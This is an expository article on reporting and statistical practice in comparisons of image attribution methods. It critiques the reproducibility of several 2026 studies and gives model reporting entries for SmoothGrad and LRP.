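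A comparison that uses new code must report every setting, with its units and formula. The choice of software can also affect the results. When Nishankar and colleagues replaced a library's version of Grad-CAM with their own minimal version, the method's average sensitivity to small image changes on one transformer fell from 1.94 to 0.27. They blame the software and the choice of layer.

Anyone repeating a comparison on new models or data also needs to know how the researchers chose their settings, because the old values may no longer be suitable. If the repeat reverses the ranking of the methods, the result is hard to interpret without a measure of uncertainty, because the original gap may have been due to chance.

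### The reporting list

| What to report | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights and preprocessing | Many sets of weights share the name "ResNet-50", and cropping and normalization determine what the network sees |
| Target score | Maps of the logit and the probability answer different questions, as do maps of the predicted and the true class |
| Library and version | Libraries have different defaults, and argument names change between releases |
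| Every setting, including unchanged defaults | A later release may have another default |
| How settings were chosen, and how many were tried | Others have to repeat the choice on new data, and the best of 50 settings owes more to luck than the only one tried |
| Seeds and number of repeats | They show whether a gap between methods exceeds the gap between two runs of one method |
| LRP composite, input limits, treatment of biases, canonization | The name "LRP" alone covers very different maps |
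| Map post-processing | Signs, channel pooling, blurring and resizing can all reorder the pixels |
| Metric parameters | The replacement value, step size and output recorded can decide the winner |
| Maps, scores for each image, and code | Others can apply a new test or a better statistical analysis without starting again |

Unchanged defaults are easy to overlook. Kuturin and colleagues also tested their detector on image generators that it hadn't seen in training, and concluded that one family of generators was the hardest, with a score of 0.850. But a default in their configuration had silently selected the wrong image encoder. With the intended encoder, the score was 0.919, close to another family's 0.921, so they withdrew the conclusion.

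Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. None of the ten earlier surveys they compare offered one. Researchers following the checklist would state the mathematical choices behind an attribution map, such as what counts as an absent feature and which reference point the method uses.

### Conference checklists

The main conferences have more general checklists. NeurIPS (2021) introduced one that borrows some wording from an earlier machine-learning reproducibility checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and two others. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, also for language processing, has items for the code's dependencies, including external libraries, and for the validation result behind each test result. Under the NeurIPS (2022) guidelines, authors should match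 their claims to how far the results can be expected to generalize to new models and data.

NeurIPS requires authors to provide some reasonable way to reproduce their results, though they don't have to release code. Authors answer the reproducibility question with Yes or No and a justification. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), a paper on a new attribution method, answers No because the submission lacks trained model files and some exact low-level settings. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) answers Yes and refers to an appendix. The first answer is more informative because it states what is missing, whereas readers have to check the second for themselves. Yet the guidelines discourage such answers by warning that a No "will not be perceived well by the reviewers".

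The checklist's question about statistics has become more detailed. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the successive versions and criticises the expansion. In 2023, authors were asked whether they reported error bars, for example over random seeds. From 2024, they were also asked to state which source of variation the error bars capture. Stating the source is useful in attribution studies because results can vary with the images, the method's random seed and the training of the network.

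All these items apply to machine-learning papers in general, so a researcher could satisfy them without mentioning the target score or how a map combines the colour channels. The three 2026 papers below show how much such details matter.

### A benchmark on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, to see whether rankings carry over from convolutional networks to transformers. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between two networks' localization rankings (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the object's box in 98% of images for ResNet-50 but in 55% for the transformer EfficientViT-B2, which is below the roughly 61% expected from a random point.

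The paper reports enough for a reader to repeat most of the testing. It gives the versions of PyTorch, Quantus and the model library, the input normalization, and the target, which is the predicted class. It also states that every map was converted to absolute values and rescaled to the range 0 to 1, that the random seed was 0, and that one faithfulness metric used 20 runs per image instead of the default 100.

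A reader could not reproduce the maps from the text, which gives no noise level or number of copies for SmoothGrad, no number of samples for LIME and no number of masks for RISE. The gradient and perturbation methods came from Captum, but the text doesn't give the version. If the researchers kept Captum's defaults, LIME used only 25 samples, which could explain why its maps were so unstable. According to the abstract, the code is available, but according to a footnote, the code and the results for each image will be released only once a journal accepts the paper.

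Because the paper states that it reduced the number of runs to 20, readers can check one of its conclusions. The metric, faithfulness correlation, changes random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the change in the model's output. With 20 runs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23, close to the spread that Nishankar and colleagues found between images (0.22 to 0.25). With 100 runs, the standard deviation would be about 0.10.

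The paper argues that the metric can't rank the methods, partly because the differences between methods are much smaller than the spread across images, a standard deviation of about 0.23. But if the images' errors are independent, the average of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.23/√1000 = 0.007. On EfficientViT-B1, the averages range from −0.047 to 0.085, a gap of more than ten standard errors, so the methods may well differ on that network. The paper's significance test checks only whether one ranking holds across all the networks, and it found no evidence of that. Anyone with the scores for each image could settle whether the methods differ on a given network.

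### Settings picked by eye

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied explanation-guided learning, which trains a network to rely on regions that people have marked. Their images showed clothing on unrelated backgrounds, with added clues, such as a coloured patch, that often revealed the class during training. Training on images of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average once the clue became random. Training that acted directly on the attribution map raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

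Dembinsky and colleagues report that they chose the settings of their attribution methods by looking at representative examples. This avoids tuning to a metric, but people may prefer maps that highlight the clothing, and one of the study's metrics rewards such maps. Any resulting bias matters less for the study's main purpose, because the same settings apply to every trained network. It would matter more for ranking SmoothGrad against LIME.

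The appendix lists most of the values, including 64 copies and a noise level of 0.15 for SmoothGrad, 64 steps for integrated gradients and 256 masks for LIME. Someone could write new code from this list, but would have to guess a few details:

- The noise level applies to normalized inputs, but the appendix doesn't give the normalization. If it divided by the standard deviation of pixels between 0 and 1, which can't exceed 0.5, the noise was at most 7.5% of the input range. That is below the 10% to 20% that Smilkov and colleagues advise.
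- One sentence describes SmoothGrad as an average of absolute gradients, while another suggests taking absolute values after averaging, which can give a very different map.
- The LIME settings don't include a kernel width or the strength of the ridge penalty.

Others can't repeat the choice of settings because the paper doesn't say which values the researchers looked at or what they looked for. It's also unclear which data they used to choose how strongly the explanations guided the training. The main text says they used the test set with random clues, but the appendix says they used the validation set. Using the test set would inflate the reported gains.

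The faithfulness metric has a less obvious problem, which readers can find because the appendix prints its formula. The metric adds up weighted differences over n removal steps, so its maximum is about (n + 1)²/(4n). For most methods, there are 20 steps, each removing 5% of the pixels, so the maximum is 5.5. For LIME and SHAP, each step removes one superpixel, and 32 superpixels give a maximum of 8.5. Unless the code corrects for this, LIME and SHAP scores are on a different scale from the others.

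Dembinsky and colleagues trained the network with five seeds for each version of guided training and ten for the unguided baseline. They released all their results, so others can check how much the gains depend on the seed.

### Heatmaps compared with uninformative maps

Kuturin and colleagues wanted to know whether a heatmap could serve as evidence that a product photograph is fake. They included three uninformative reference maps in every test: random noise, a blob in the centre and the output of an edge filter. For each image, they blurred regions in the order given by a map and measured how far the detector's score fell. They then subtracted the result for the random map on the same image.

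Of the 17 other maps, 12 beat the random map on 200 photographs with small AI edits, and 8 beat it on 60 fully generated images. A map beat the random one if the 95% interval of its average advantage lay above zero. RISE had the largest advantage on the edited photographs (0.177), and occlusion had the largest on the generated images (0.113). No map beat the random one on the edited photographs with an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real.

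The centre and edge maps show why one reference map isn't enough. In these tests of faithfulness, neither beat the random map. In tests of localization, they were hard to beat:

| Map | Overlap with the edited area | Highest point inside the edited area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kuturin and colleagues' combined method | 0.466 | 44% |
| Centre blob | 0.462 | 56% |
| Edge filter | 0.380 | 65% |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 60.5% |
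| Random | 0.170 | 7.5% |

Occlusion looks good next to the random map, but it scores much worse on overlap than a blob that ignores both the image and the detector. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* uses two edge filters and explanations of an untrained network as references. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* treats random scores as a lower bound and the known correct explanation, where there is one, as the best possible result.

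Kuturin and colleagues document their work unusually well. A table at the end lists the data, model, run and seed behind almost every figure and table. Independent retraining of ten of their twelve main detector runs reproduced the reported numbers. But the raw results are on the team's own computing cluster, so outsiders can check the procedure but not recalculate a particular number. The team also didn't record which revisions of five public detectors it downloaded, and the method descriptions don't give SmoothGrad's noise level or number of copies.

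The ranking also depends on using blur as the replacement. On the earlier detector, switching from blur to the mean colour turned the superpixel methods' average disadvantage into an advantage, though neither result was statistically clear. This check was not repeated on the final detector.

They also did not correct for multiple tests. The main table has 34 intervals, 17 for each set of images. If no map had a real advantage, we would expect fewer than one of the 34 to lie above zero by chance, but 20 do. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that all 20 would survive a strict correction, one of them narrowly, so the missing correction probably doesn't change the result here.

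### The statistics a comparison needs

Methods should be compared on the same images, using the difference in score for each image. Suppose two methods get these scores:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If we treat the two columns as separate samples, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to show which method is better. Most of that error comes from some images being easier than others, which affects both methods. The standard error of the paired differences is only 0.004, so A is clearly better on images like these.

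This calculation assumes that the images are independent. Kuturin and colleagues found that their 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes, so they calculated some intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole scenes: they drew scenes at random many times and recalculated the average each time. These intervals were 5% to 64% wider than those from resampling single photographs.

Measuring how much a result depends on the seed requires repeating the whole run with several seeds, because an interval over images from a single run doesn't show this. Given n runs with standard deviation s, a 95% interval for the mean is the mean ± t·s/√n, where t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. Kuturin and colleagues report a detector score of 0.892 with a standard deviation of 0.007 over three seeds, so the interval runs from about 0.875 to 0.909. With five seeds and the same standard deviation,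 it would be half as wide.

Comparing many methods produces false positives. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about four pairs would appear to differ even if all the methods were equally good. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference.) Nishankar and colleagues tested five metrics, and the correction raised the p-value for one of them from 0.011 to 0.055, just above the threshold. They rightly treat that metric as inconclusive instead of concluding that the methods are equal.

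To test whether methods differ consistently across networks, they used the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance. The follow-up Nemenyi test gives the gap in average rank needed for two methods to count as different. For 11 methods and eight networks, this gap is 5.34 ranks, about half the scale. It shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so halving it would take 32 networks. Using more images wouldn't reduce it, because each network counts as one observation regardless of the number of images.

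### Two example entries

These entries are for an imaginary comparison of SmoothGrad and LRP, with made-up but realistic values. The SmoothGrad entry also covers what the two methods share.

| Item | SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- |
| Model | VGG-16 with batch normalization, torchvision 0.21.0, weights `IMAGENET1K_V1`, file hash in the archive |
| Images | 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs not used to choose settings, list in the archive |
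| Preprocessing | Shorter side resized to 256 pixels, central 224 by 224 crop, channel means 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 and standard deviations 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 |
| Target score | Logit of the predicted class |
| Software | Captum 0.9.0, PyTorch 2.6.0, `NoiseTunnel` around `Saliency` with `abs=False` |
| Settings | 200 copies (`nt_samples=200`); σ = 0.71 on normalized inputs, or 15% of the range from −2.12 to 2.64; all other arguments at their defaults, listed in the archive |
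| How chosen | σ fixed in advance as the middle of the recommended range, no other value tried; copies doubled from 25 until maps from two seeds had a rank correlation above 0.95 on 100 separate images |
| Seeds | 0 to 4, with results given for each |
| Post-processing | Signed gradients averaged over copies, then absolute values summed over channels; no capping, blurring or rescaling |
| Metric | Deletion, highest attribution first, 224 pixels per step, replaced by 0 after normalization (the mean colour); logit of the originally predicted class; area under the whole curve |
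| Archive | Maps, scores for each image and code, under a permanent identifier |

The LRP entry uses the same model, images, preprocessing, target score, metric and archive as the SmoothGrad entry, but it keeps the signs of the attributions.

| Item | LRP composite |
| --- | --- |
| Software | Zennit 1.0.0, PyTorch 2.6.0, composite `EpsilonGammaBox` |
| Starting relevance | The target logit at its own output neuron, 0 at all others |
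| First convolution | zᴮ-rule, with lower limits −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 and upper limits 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 for red, green and blue |
| Other 12 convolutions | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 |
| Three fully connected layers | ε-rule, ε = 0.000001 |
| Max pooling | All relevance to the largest activation |
| Biases | Included, so they absorb part of the relevance |
| Canonization | Each batch normalization layer merged into the convolution before it; no logit changed by more than 0.001 on 100 images |
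| How chosen | Recommended composite, no other setting tried |
| Seeds | None, since the method uses no random draws; one run |
| Post-processing | Signed relevances summed over channels; no capping, blurring or rescaling |
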